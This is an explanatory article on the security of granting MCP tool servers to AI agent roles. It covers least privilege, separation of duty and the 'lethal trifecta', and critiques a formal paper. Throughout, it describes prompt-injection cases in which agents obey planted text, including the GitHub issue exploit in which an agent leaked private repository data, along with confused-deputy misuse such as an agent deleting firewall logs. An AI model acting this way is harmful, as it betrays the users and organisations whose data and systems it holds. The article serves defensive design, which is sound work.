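# Granting an AI agent role another tool server: least privilege and the risk of combinations

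## Tool servers, agent roles and the decision to grant access

An AI agent is a large language model that works through tools, which are functions that look something up or change something. It reads a task, calls a tool, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Agents commonly reach tools through tool servers, programs that each offer one or more tools over a shared protocol. The usual protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) treats it as the de facto standard, in use across business, finance, law and software development.

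An organisation that runs agents has to decide which tool servers each agent may use, and roles are a convenient way to do this. An agent role is a named set of permissions, such as "support triage" or "release engineering", that fixes which servers and tools an agent doing that job may use. A grant adds a server, or some of its tools, to a role. Somebody has to approve or refuse each grant, and somebody may later have to audit it. The decision is hard because tools that may look harmless separately can do harm together. For example, an agent with one server that reads customer records and another that posts to the web can publish the records if it reads text containing instructions to do so.

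### How an agent calls a tool

In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), who work for security and MCP vendors, divide an MCP system into host, client and server. The host is the application the user interacts with, and it runs the model. The host uses the client to exchange messages with a server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page describes how tools are listed and called in the current revision, dated 28 July 2026. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its arguments. The host puts these into the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces anything. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, the server runs the function, and the result goes into the context. For example, a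 call to `get_weather` with the location "New York" returns a short description of temperature and cloud, which the model reads alongside the user's request and the rest of its context.

The model chooses its tool calls as it works, rather than following a sequence written in advance. It chooses by reading the tools' descriptions, as Rodrigues and Vas (2026) point out in *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*, whereas a human developer would read the documentation. Servers can also offer resources (data the model can read) and prompts (reusable templates), so text from a server can sometimes reach the model without going through a tool.

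Data can pass through the model between two unconnected servers. In a shopping example from the protocol's documentation, a tool called `create_basket` returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into its next call, to `add_item`. The protocol treats the identifier as an ordinary string. A customer's bank details are also an ordinary string, so the model can copy them from one server's result into another server's arguments in the same way. The NSA paper similarly notes that the client may share information freely with several servers that never communicate directly.

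A person could review each tool call before it runs. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require any particular approval process, and a host that never prompts for approval can still conform.

A server may add or drop tools over time. Under the July revision, a client is notified of this only if it has opted in to change notices, which the server "should" then send. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that even a trusted server can silently add a tool, which the agent may then be able to use without anyone's approval. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's list of changes, tool lists no longer vary between connections under the same revision. They may still vary with the authorization that the client presents. To see the same list as the agent, an approver should therefore request it with the role's own credentials,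 since those of an administrator or a trial account may return a different one.

### What a grant adds to a role

MCP has no ready-made place for a role. The NSA paper, which predates the July revision, found that the protocol lacked support for exchanging role-based permissions when a connection starts, and that many implementations with authentication still did not distinguish reading from creating, updating or deleting. The organisation has to build the role around the protocol. Errico and colleagues propose lists of allowed and blocked tools for each role, which the client can enforce, or a proxy between client and servers. (A gateway, a service that presents many servers through one address, can do the same job.)

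A role consists of the tools that the model can call and the credentials with which those tools act, and a reviewer needs to check both. In the documentation that GitHub (2026) published in June with version 1.4.0 of its own MCP server, three of the tools deal with automated workflows. `actions_list` lists them, `actions_get` fetches details, and `actions_run_trigger` can start one. All three require the same credential scope, `repo`, so a reviewer who looked only at the credential could not tell a role that watches workflows from a role that starts them. It is just as easy to make the mistake of checking only the tools. A single file-reading tool may seem modest even if its token gives it access to many files, and the NSA paper describes users of the GitHub server giving it blanket access across private and public repositories.

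Granting a whole server takes the least effort, and it can add dozens of tools with one approval. Errico and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the official GitHub server exposed over 90 tools, including `delete_file` and `delete_workflow_run_logs`, and that the definitions alone took up more than 46,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). They took the figure from another source, and it does not describe a default installation today. GitHub (2025) had already announced a shorter default list in October, and according to the June 2026 documentation, the server turns on five of its twenty tool groups by default. Another GitHub page lists only three default groups. The keyword `all` still turns on everything. Because GitHub's own pages differ, the tool list that the server returns is better evidence than the documentation.

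The number of tools is a poor measure of how much access a grant gives, because one tool can do several things. Part of GitHub's reduction came from merging its pull-request tools into fewer tools that it describes as more powerful. `actions_get` now takes a "method" argument that determines whether it returns a workflow's details, fetches the URL of a run's logs or downloads a build artifact.

Access to a tool server does not have to include all of its tools. Since December 2025, GitHub has let customers of its hosted server enable individual tools by name (GitHub, 2025), and the June 2026 version has a read-only mode that removes every tool that can write data, even if the configuration explicitly requests it. Errico and colleagues found that such controls are rare on the host side. If neither the server nor the host can narrow the list, the approver can only grant all the tools or none,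 unless a proxy filters them.

### Least privilege

The rule for how much access to grant is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the design principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the harm an accident or error can do. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes improper use of a privilege less likely.

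In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries call strict adherence to the principle of least privilege critical for agents. Their examples of excessive access are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Google Cloud likewise advises giving the agent its own identity, with only the permissions its tasks need.

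Least privilege limits an agent to the tools it needs, but those needs are hard to establish in advance. With a conventional program, a reviewer can read the code and see which files it opens. Errico and colleagues observe that no one can determine beforehand which tools an agent will call in what order, and that people value agents for this very reason, because they want an agent that meets an error to try another approach. Whoever grants access therefore has to estimate what the job requires, and is tempted to overestimate.

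A more important limit here is that least privilege, applied tool by tool, removes permissions the job doesn't need but gives little help with useful tools that are dangerous in combination. A support agent may need to read tickets, look up accounts and write to customers. The job requires each permission, but together they can still let the agent leak account details to whoever wrote the ticket. Access control has a different rule for such combinations, separation of duty, which bars the same party from holding or using certain permissions together. Saltzer and Schroeder's concern with interactions among privileged programs already suggested looking beyond individual tools.

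### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A ticket can cause a leak because the model has no dependable way to distinguish instructions from the people it works for from instructions in the material it is working on. In the resulting attack, which the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection, someone places text in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the weakness to the user's request, the web page and the email all being joined into one sequence of tokens. If a page contains an instruction to fetch the user's private data and email it to some address, a model asked only to summarise the page may well do so.

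He separates this from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and may never see the injected text, and the attacker needs no access to the organisation's systems. In an example from Errico and colleagues, a customer writes in a support ticket that, to debug the problem, the agent should compress all the logs it can reach and upload them to an address the customer supplies. The server that delivers this ticket is working correctly, but a server can also be malicious. Errico and colleagues built one with a harmless documentation tool and a feedback tool that returned a message saying company policy required the agent to collect configuration files and send them back.

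Defences can lower the odds that injected text succeeds. Google Cloud recommends marking off outside text with delimiters, telling the model never to treat that text as instructions, and screening calls and responses. Willison objects that models do not behave identically every time and that an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so a filter advertised as catching 95% of attacks would earn a failing grade in web security. For someone deciding on a permission that will stand for months, it seems safer to assume, as he does, that some injected text will get through, and to ask what actions it could then trigger.

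In computer security, that situation has been called the confused deputy problem since 1988. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. He had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

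An AI agent closely fits the description of a confused deputy, because it holds the organisation's credentials and takes direction from text. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, sends carefully worded requests, and gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity. Prompt injection is one way to confuse the deputy, and the guidance also describes a simpler one, in which an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no right to delete the logs, but the agent has write access across the file system and deletes them.

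### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination of three kinds of tool that leads to data theft the lethal trifecta. An untrusted-content tool (U) brings in text that an outsider could have written. A private-data tool (P) reads data that an outsider should not see. An outbound tool (O) can send data somewhere an outsider can read it. An agent with all three can take an instruction from a stranger through U, collect the data through P and deliver it through O.

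All three capabilities are common. Willison notes that reading private data is among the most common reasons for giving an agent tools. Any agent that handles mail, tickets, web pages or bug reports takes in text from outsiders. Reviewers are most likely to miss the outbound capability, because a tool can have it without being designed to send anything. If a tool can make a web request, even to load an image, the address it requests can contain the stolen data, and so can a link that the user clicks. One tool often has several of these capabilities. An email tool receives messages from anyone, reads a private inbox and can usually send. The GitHub server had all three, since it could read public issues that anyone could file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that could expose the private contents. By June 2025, researchers had reported thefts of this kind against more than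 a dozen commercial products.

The trifecta is a good, quick test for theft because removing any one of its three parts breaks the path. An agent that reads strangers' messages and private records but cannot send data out has no way to deliver the records to a stranger. If the agent has no access to private data, an attacker has nothing to steal.

The trifecta test was not designed to cover other kinds of harm. Google Cloud gives the example of a database record that contains an instruction to call a tool named `delete_all`. The agent needs only the record and the tool to obey, not private data or an outbound channel. The procurement agent's payments and the deleted firewall logs fall outside the trifecta for the same reason. Covering these cases requires another letter, C, for a state-changing tool, meaning one that alters, deletes, pays, publishes or runs something. U and C together can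 be enough for serious damage. A role that passes the trifecta test because it lacks an outbound tool may still let a stranger delete everything in a database.

A dangerous combination is a set of tools that together allow an outcome the organisation forbids, though no single tool in the set allows it. The trifecta is the best-known example when separate tools supply its parts. Each organisation decides which outcomes to forbid, and a bank will decide differently from a software company.

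### The question for the approver

Suppose a support role can read customers' tickets, look up their accounts and write notes that only staff see. It has access to untrusted content (U) and private data (P), but it cannot send data outside the company. A team asks to add a server that fetches public web pages so that the agent can consult product manuals. A review of that server alone would find no access to private data. Once the role has the server, though, a customer can write a ticket telling the agent to fetch a page on the customer's own site, with another customer's account details appended to the address. If the agent complies, the first customer can read those details in the site's access log. This leak requires both the role's existing access and the new server.

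Let *R* be the tools already in the role, *S* the tools the grant would add, and *F(X)* the set of outcomes that an agent with tools *X* could bring about, whether it follows its owner's instructions or a stranger's. A review of the new server examines *F(S)*. The approver also has to look for outcomes in *F(R ∪ S)* that are in neither *F(R)* nor *F(S)*. These outcomes require tools from both sets.

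## Why servers that pass review separately can be unsafe together

### When the job needs every tool

A role can satisfy least privilege and still be dangerous. The support agent that reads tickets, looks up accounts and writes to customers is one example, and an agent that handles supplier invoices is another. The invoice agent reads invoices that suppliers send by email (U), looks up the prices the company has agreed with each supplier (P), and writes back when an amount looks wrong (O). The job needs all three tools, so least privilege gives the reviewer no reason to refuse any of them. But a supplier can put a line in an invoice telling the agent to list a competitor's prices in its reply.

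In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) note that an attacker may manipulate an agent into exceeding its authority even under least privilege. One method, which they call capability chaining, joins harmless calls into a harmful sequence, such as reading a file and then emailing it. They propose to block this with privilege boundedness, a property that requires the agent's effective permissions never to exceed either those it has been granted or those declared by the tools it is using. But an agent that holds both the file reader and the email tool stays within its permissions while it emails the file, so the property would not block their own example. Another property in their framework, data confinement, could catch the leak because it limits data flow between groups of servers with different levels of trust. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented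 the framework, so nobody knows how well either property would work in practice.

### Least privilege for each sub-task

A defender of least privilege can reply that this argument defines the job too broadly. Handling an invoice has stages that need different tools, so the work could be split across three sessions, none of which holds all three tools. The first would read the invoice and extract its number and amount. The second would compare the amount with the agreed price without receiving the invoice's text. The third would send a standard query if the amount and the price differ.

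Access control already offers something similar for human users. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, discuss a constraint that stops a user from activating two particular roles in the same session. The American standard for role-based access control describes this constraint as supporting least privilege, because a user's permissions then vary with the task.

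Applied to agents, the idea would remove many dangerous combinations, but only under three conditions. First, the agent has to lose its context along with its tools at the end of each stage. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in the invoice will still be in the context when the agent gets the email tool. Second, the stages have to pass each other only narrow data, such as an amount that software can check is a number, because a free-text summary of the invoice can carry the attacker's instruction. Third, something other than the model has to choose the next stage, because injected text can lead the model to pick the one the attacker needs.

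Some sub-tasks are also hard to divide. When a supplier writes to ask why a payment was short, the agent has to read the question, check the account and write an answer that depends on both. Standard replies may cover the common questions, but for an unusual one the agent needs all three tools in the same session. Granting tools by sub-task therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the cases in which least privilege gives no grounds for refusing a tool. For the remaining cases, the reviewer needs a rule about combinations.

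### Separation of duty

Offices used such a rule, sometimes called the two-man rule, long before computers did. Li and colleagues trace its first appearance in computer security to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which also set out least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Prompt injection is one such deception.

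David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duty central to commercial security in 1987. Their example, which Li and colleagues retell, is the purchase of goods. The steps are placing the order, checking the supplier's invoice against it, confirming that the goods arrived and match the invoice, and authorising payment. A company might require at least three people for the four steps and forbid whoever placed the order from authorising the payment. This goes beyond least privilege, because it bars a clerk in a small office from doing both even though the clerk may legitimately need to.

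Besides their concern about fraud, Clark and Wilson pointed out that a computer usually cannot look into the warehouse. It can only compare records, and the comparison is more reliable if different people made them. An agent has the same limitation. If one agent can both record deliveries and authorise payments, an injected instruction could make it record a delivery that never happened, and its own check of the invoice against the delivery record would then succeed.

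A company can enforce separation of duty statically or dynamically. Under the static form, administrators assign permissions so that no group of fewer than *k* people holds everything a sensitive task requires. Li and colleagues write such a policy as ssod⟨{*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}, *k*⟩, where the *p*s are the permissions the task requires. If we treat each kind of tool as one permission, a ban on the lethal trifecta is ssod⟨{U, P, O}, 2⟩, which means no single party may have all three. Under the dynamic form, anyone may hold all the permissions, but the system records who performs each step and stops, for example, the person who placed an order from also paying for it.

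The static form can miss conflicts between permissions held at different times, which matters for agents. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses his permission to order, and then receives permission to authorise payments. He can then authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An administrator could create the same problem in an agent role by replacing one server with another while the agent still has unfinished tasks or stored notes. The tool list would look safe before and after the change. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the active tasks that involve a permission before revoking it, or keeping a history for those tasks.

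### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gives a mathematical form to the financial-services rule that an analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans may not advise its competitor. The policy groups the files on each company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A person may open at most one dataset in each class. A new analyst can start with either of two oil companies and add a bank later, but an analyst who has opened Oil Company A's files can no longer open Oil Company B's.

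The military models of the time decided access by comparing a file's label with the reader's clearance. Under the Chinese Wall, access depends on what the reader has already seen, so the same request can be acceptable from one analyst but not from another. The decision to grant a tool server should likewise depend on what the role can already access. The web-page server that would endanger the support role may be fine for a role that reads only public documents.

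Brewer and Nash saw that two people who each obey the rule can break it together. Suppose one analyst may read Oil Company A's files and the bank's, and another may read Oil Company B's files and the bank's. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them there. The model therefore restricts writing as well as reading. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992) describes the policy's aim as preventing information flows that create a conflict of interest. Two agents that share a ticket system or a folder can pass data to each other as the analysts could through the bank's files.

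Brewer and Nash also warn against treating one person as a separate subject in each program they use, since anyone could then get round the wall by switching programs. A model connected to two tool servers is likewise one subject using two programs, however carefully the servers' owners keep them apart.

The Chinese Wall is too restrictive for the trifecta, however. It forbids pairs, but any two of the trifecta's three parts may be acceptable together. Placing U and P in one conflict class would stop the theft, but it would also stop an agent from looking up the customer whose message it is reading, even if the agent had no way to send anything out.

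### Why mutually exclusive roles miss a new grant

Role-based access control, in which people receive permissions by joining roles, usually implements separation of duty by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive. For example, nobody can join both "purchasing" and "payments". Li and colleagues object that this confuses the objective with the mechanism. The objective is to prevent any one person from both ordering and paying. The rule achieves this only as long as each role keeps the permissions it had when the rule was written. If an administrator gives the purchasing role permission to pay, everyone in it can do both, and the system reports no violation.

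Adding a tool server to an agent role is this kind of change, because it changes what the role contains but not which roles the agent has. An organisation that relies on a list of incompatible roles could therefore find every exclusion satisfied, approve the grant, and still create a role that holds the whole trifecta.

Li and colleagues also worked out how hard the checks are. Checking whether any single user holds every permission in a forbidden set is fast, because a program only has to gather each user's permissions and compare them with the set. Checking whether a group of users together holds them all is coNP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case, although the difficulty grows much more with the size of the group than with the number of users. Checking whether a list of exclusive roles enforces a policy is also coNP-complete, even when each exclusion covers two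 roles and the policy concerns a single user. For one agent role, testing the combined permissions directly is therefore easier and more reliable than maintaining exclusions and hoping they are sufficient.

### Two employees and one model

Separation of duty works among people because the parties are independent. A dishonest buyer who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived has to find an accomplice in accounts, trust that person to keep quiet and probably share the money. The accomplice may refuse, and either of them may report the other. An outsider attempting the same fraud has to deceive both of them.

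An attacker has a much easier task when one agent holds both permissions. Suppose a forged request fools a careful clerk one time in 20. Two clerks who judge it independently would both be fooled one time in 400. With a single agent, the attacker's chance may stay close to one in 20, because the text that got the model to read the private record is still in its context when it decides whether to send the record. The attack can still fail at either step, but the two decisions are no longer independent. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, gives the example of the GitHub theft, in which one malicious issue was enough to make an agent retrieve private data and expose it.

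Assigning the tools to different servers does not restore this independence, since one model still reads all the results and decides what to send. Using two agents helps more, as long as the attacker's text cannot reach both. If the agent that reads invoices passes its notes to the agent that pays them, the notes may include an instruction from an invoice. If both agents run on the same model, wording that works on one may well work on the other. The human analogy is still useful for deciding which powers to keep apart, but separating them gives less protection than the analogy implies unless something also limits what passes between the agents.

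### A formal version of the problem

Spera (2026) formalizes this point in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, using a directed hypergraph to model capabilities and the rules that connect them. Each rule has one or more inputs and one or more outputs. It fires only when all of its inputs are present, and its outputs then become available too. In an ordinary graph, each arrow starts from a single point, so the graph cannot show that two capabilities are needed together unless someone adds an artificial point to represent the pair.

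The closure of a set *A* of capabilities, written cl(*A*), is everything obtainable from *A* by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A program computes it in rounds, starting with *A*. In each round, it applies every rule whose inputs it already has and adds the outputs. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, an agent starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and retrieving the traveller's profile. Understanding the request makes flight search, hotel search and a visa check available. The two searches and the profile together let the agent optimise the price, which makes the bookings possible. After five rounds, the agent has all twelve capabilities in the example.

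A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, using three capabilities and one rule:

- The capabilities are *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and *f* is forbidden.
- The only rule takes *u*₁ and *u*₂ together and produces *f*.
- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, so *u*₁ is safe alone. In the same way, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, so *u*₂ is safe alone.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, so the two together are unsafe.

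In the terms of the earlier approver's question, *F(X)* is the closure of *X*, and *f* is an outcome in *F(R ∪ S)* but in neither *F(R)* nor *F(S)*. If tool *u*₁ reads strangers' messages and tool *u*₂ deletes database records, *f* might be a deletion that a stranger ordered.

The trifecta needs one more input. Its rule takes U, P and O and produces a leak, so each pair is safe and only the full set is unsafe. Testing a new server against each existing server in turn goes further than server-by-server review, but it still misses the trifecta when three servers supply one part each, because all three pairs pass. Acharya and Gupta propose a pairwise control, a table that lists for every two tools whether an agent may call one after the other. It could stop the trifecta only by prohibiting some pair outright, such as sending an email after reading a customer record, even when no outsider's text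 was involved.

Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new. Logicians and database researchers have long studied rules that need several inputs, and security researchers have studied attacks that combine privileges for decades. In a second paper, Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, makes the connection explicit by translating the model into Datalog, a language for querying databases with logical rules. The trifecta becomes a single line:

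has(U) ∧ has(P) ∧ has(O) ⇒ forbidden

The translation has some practical value because existing rule engines can evaluate such a line, and a reviewer can follow their derivation of "forbidden" to see which tools led to it. When the rules change slightly, there are also methods that can update a Datalog result without repeating the whole computation.

An organisation that checks each server individually can have a formal guarantee about the whole if the check is strict enough. If it refuses every outbound tool on every server, and no other tools can combine to provide an outbound channel, then no role will ever contain the trifecta, but no agent will be able to send anything either. Spera concludes that checking components individually can never give a formal guarantee about the whole, however careful the design, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. The proof shows that a reviewer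 can't approve each server because it is harmless alone and then assume that the role is harmless too.

### What the 42.6% figure measures

Spera reports that 42.6% of real multi-tool trajectories (recorded sequences of tool calls) contain joint dependencies. A joint dependency is a step that needs the results of two or more earlier steps, as price optimisation does in the Paris example. The overall rate comes from 900 trajectories in two public benchmarks, ToolBench (47.4%) and TaskBench (36.5%).

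None of these trajectories was an attack, and the count does not distinguish harmful combinations from useful ones. Comparing a flight with a hotel counts the same as combining a stranger's instruction with a customer's record, so the figure is not the chance that a role is dangerous. Spera states that it shows no production safety incident. It supports the modest claim that agents' tasks often need several capabilities at once, so a model of tools that represents only one-to-one dependencies would misdescribe many of those tasks.

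Even as a count of dependencies, the figure is provisional. An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the sample. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but Spera concedes that the rule may systematically count too many or too few. The same team processed both benchmarks, and the results for two more are still marked as pending.

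### Two claims in the paper that fail

The three-capability proof is short enough to check by hand, so readers don't have to trust its author. Other parts of the paper require more caution because at least two of its theorems are wrong, and it is a single-author preprint from Minerva CQ, a company with a provisional patent on the methods.

According to one of them, closure has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. Spera's own three-capability example contradicts this. The gains, starting with no capabilities, are as follows.

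| Capabilities added | Closure | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Empty | 0 |
| *u*₁ | *u*₁ | 1 |
| *u*₂ | *u*₂ | 1 |
| *u*₁ and *u*₂ | *u*₁, *u*₂, *f* | 3 |

*u*₂ contributes 1 when added to nothing but 2 when added after *u*₁, because it then also brings *f*. The proof relies on a result about rank functions, which count the independent elements in a set. Rank functions have diminishing returns, but the size of a closure generally doesn't. Spera uses the claim of diminishing returns to guarantee that choosing capabilities greedily, one at a time, achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible gain, so that guarantee fails too.

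A new server can add more risk than any server granted before it, because it can supply the one missing part of a dangerous combination. An approver can easily make the mistake of assuming that a twenty-first server adds little danger to a role that already has twenty.

The other faulty theorem concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed. You can test whether a set *B* is minimally unsafe by computing its closure to confirm that it contains something forbidden, then recomputing the closure with each member removed in turn to confirm that it contains nothing forbidden. This takes |*B*| + 1 closure computations, or four for the trifecta, and each takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule set. Spera claims that testing for minimal unsafety is coNP-complete, and the Datalog paper repeats the claim. It can be right only if many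 problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are actually easy. Spera's proof even lists these same computations, as ways to show that a set is not minimally unsafe.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can take a lot of computation because there may be so many. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires twenty ingredients, and either of two tools can supply each one. The role has only forty tools but 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal unsafe sets. The trifecta is much more manageable, with 1,000 flow paths when there are ten tools of each kind. Spera suggests computing the complete list in advance and comparing each new combination with it. An approver examining one role does not need the list, because a single closure computation is enough to determine whether the role can reach a forbidden outcome.

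### One check covers every subset

Invariant Labs argues that because an agent may use any combination of its tools, securing it properly requires considering every possible subset of them (the power set). Twenty tools have over a million subsets, and ninety, roughly the number that Errico and colleagues reported for GitHub's server, have about 10²⁷. If reviewers really had to examine each subset, they could not check a large role.

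Fortunately, the subsets are not separate problems. An agent with more tools can still make every sequence of calls that it could make with fewer, since it is free to ignore the extra ones. Adding tools can therefore add reachable outcomes but cannot take any away:

if *X* ⊆ *Y*, then *F(X)* ⊆ *F(Y)*.

This property is called monotonicity. Every subset *X* of the combined role satisfies *F(X)* ⊆ *F(R ∪ S)*, so if the full set can reach nothing forbidden, neither can any subset. Spera proves the equivalent statement that every subset of a safe set is safe, and Spera adds in the Datalog paper that safety "can only be lost, never gained" as capabilities accumulate. One computation on the full set replaces the million. (Invariant Labs' own scanner does not enumerate subsets either; it builds a graph of possible tool sequences and searches that.)

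If the full set fails, computing *F(R)* and *F(S)* as well shows whether the new server is the cause. A forbidden outcome in *F(R)* was already reachable before the grant, one in *F(S)* is reachable with the new server alone, and one in neither arises from the combination. To find a specific group of tools responsible, the reviewer can remove tools one at a time, putting a tool back only if the outcome becomes unreachable without it. The remaining tools form a minimal unsafe set, which is usually small enough to explain to the team that asked for the grant.

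Monotonicity applies to what an agent could do, but not to how likely it is to do it. An agent with two hundred tools may choose badly among them and fail at an attack that an agent with three would carry out. The approver should still assess everything the agent could do.

Protective tools are an exception. Suppose one server screens outgoing messages, and the check counts it as blocking all private data. Removing that server makes a leak reachable, so a subset of the role is more dangerous than the whole. The simplest remedy is to compute *F* without such protections and consider separately how much they reduce the risk. The check also depends on its rules being complete. If nobody has recorded that an image-loading tool can send data out, the full set and every subset will pass because of that omission.

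### Tools that change permissions

All this assumes that the agent cannot alter its own permissions. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman dropped that assumption in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and permissions in the cells. Commands could add or remove permissions and create rows and columns. They proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every such system, whether a given permission could ever leak into a cell that did not have it. With suitable commands, the table can imitate any computer program, so such a procedure could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

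An ordinary agent role avoids this result because it has a finite list of tools and a fixed set of rules, so the closure computation must eventually have nothing left to add and stop. This holds even for a tool that changes permissions, if its reach is limited. If an agent can enable any of fifty servers in a company catalogue, the reviewer can write a rule under which holding that tool yields every tool on all fifty, and compute the closure as before. The role will probably fail the review, but the computation will finish and give the correct answer.

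If a tool lets the agent install any server it finds on the internet, or create accounts and assign them new permissions, the reviewer cannot list in advance what the agent might add. The same is true of a general command line on a machine that stores the agent's configuration. The cautious course is to assume that a role with such a tool can reach every forbidden outcome, and to refuse the grant unless something outside the agent's control limits what the tool can change.

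## How common dangerous combinations are and how often attacks on them succeed

Only two of 1,360 public MCP servers had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but 370 (27.2%) had at least one, according to *Parasites in the Toolchain* by Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025). They collected the servers from two public directories and an open-source list, then tested what the servers' 12,230 tools could do. They confirmed at least one part of the trifecta in 1,062 tools (8.7%).

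### What the census counted

Untrusted-content tools (U) appeared on 128 servers, private-data tools (P) on 155 and outbound tools (O) on 96. The three types of tool tend to come from different kinds of product. Outbound tools appeared on 37% of communication and email servers, private-data tools on 29% of software development and testing servers, and untrusted-content tools on 28% of social media servers. Of these 370 servers, 82 were popular enough to have at least 100 stars on GitHub.

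A reviewer who rejected only servers with the whole trifecta would reject two of the 1,360. Among the rest, there would still be about 1.8 million ways to choose one server for each part of the trifecta, though many of those combinations would make poor attacks.

The real share of risky servers is probably higher than 27.2%. Zhao and colleagues first used a language model and human reviewers to judge tools from their descriptions, and flagged 5,666 as suspect. They then had Cursor, an AI code editor, call the suspect tools, and counted a tool only if the log showed it fetching outside text, reading private data or sending data out. About four in five suspect tools dropped out. Some were presumably harmless, but the team never properly tested others. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the team could not obtain, in some cases because registration required a credit card or a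 company login. Others needed databases or other software that would have cost too much to set up. A tool that went uncounted because the team lacked access would still work for a business with the right account.

The sample also covered only servers that a user can install and start with a single command, which leaves out services that vendors offer only on their own machines. The published breakdown by combination sums to 368 servers instead of 370, and it implies 127 servers with U and 156 with P. These discrepancies are too small to affect what follows.

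### The chance that a role collects all three parts

Suppose an organisation picks *n* servers at random from the census, each pick independent of the others. The chance that at least one of them supplies U is 1 − (1 − 128/1,360)ⁿ. Putting 155 or 96 in place of 128 gives the chances for P and O. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of the chance that the role ends up with the whole trifecta:

[1 − (1 − 0.094)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − 0.114)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − 0.071)ⁿ]

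For ten servers this is 0.63 × 0.70 × 0.52, or about 23%.

The multiplication assumes that a server with one part is no more or less likely to have another. A more exact calculation using the published overlaps gives slightly lower figures for small roles. A larger correction would raise the figures. If none of the confirmed servers was among the 30% that needed unobtainable tokens, the confirmed cases come from about 952 servers, and the rates for U, P and O rise to 13%, 16% and 10%. The last column of the table applies those rates to every server.

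| Servers in the role | Simple estimate | With the published overlaps | If the 30% resemble the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| 10 | 23% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | 60% | 60% | 81% |

If a role already has U and P and lacks only O, the next random server has a 7% chance of supplying it. If ten random servers are added, the chance that at least one supplies O is 52%.

People choose servers for a job rather than at random, and many jobs, such as handling supplier invoices, need one tool of each kind. The census's categories give a sense of how much this raises the chance of a dangerous combination. For one information-retrieval server, one development server and one communication server, the chance that they supply U, P and O respectively is 24% × 29% × 37%, or about 2.6%. For three servers picked at random, the chance that they supply one part each, in any order, is about 0.5%.

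An organisation can also choose servers more narrowly than at random. If an analyst's role has ten servers that all query internal databases, each provides P, and the role may never acquire the other two parts of the trifecta. The estimate therefore cannot replace examining an actual role, but it does show that an organisation can approve only ordinary servers, none of which has the whole trifecta, and still have a substantial chance of assembling it.

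### GitHub, Atlassian, and Cursor with Jira

Although the census found only two servers with all three parts, some of the best-known demonstrations needed just one server. For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones, and filed a malicious issue in the public one. The account's owner then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and opened a public pull request that revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

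The GitHub server alone was enough for the attack because its credential covered both public and private repositories. The server's code had no bug, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Claude Desktop, the agent's host, asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose to allow calls permanently and stop watching them.

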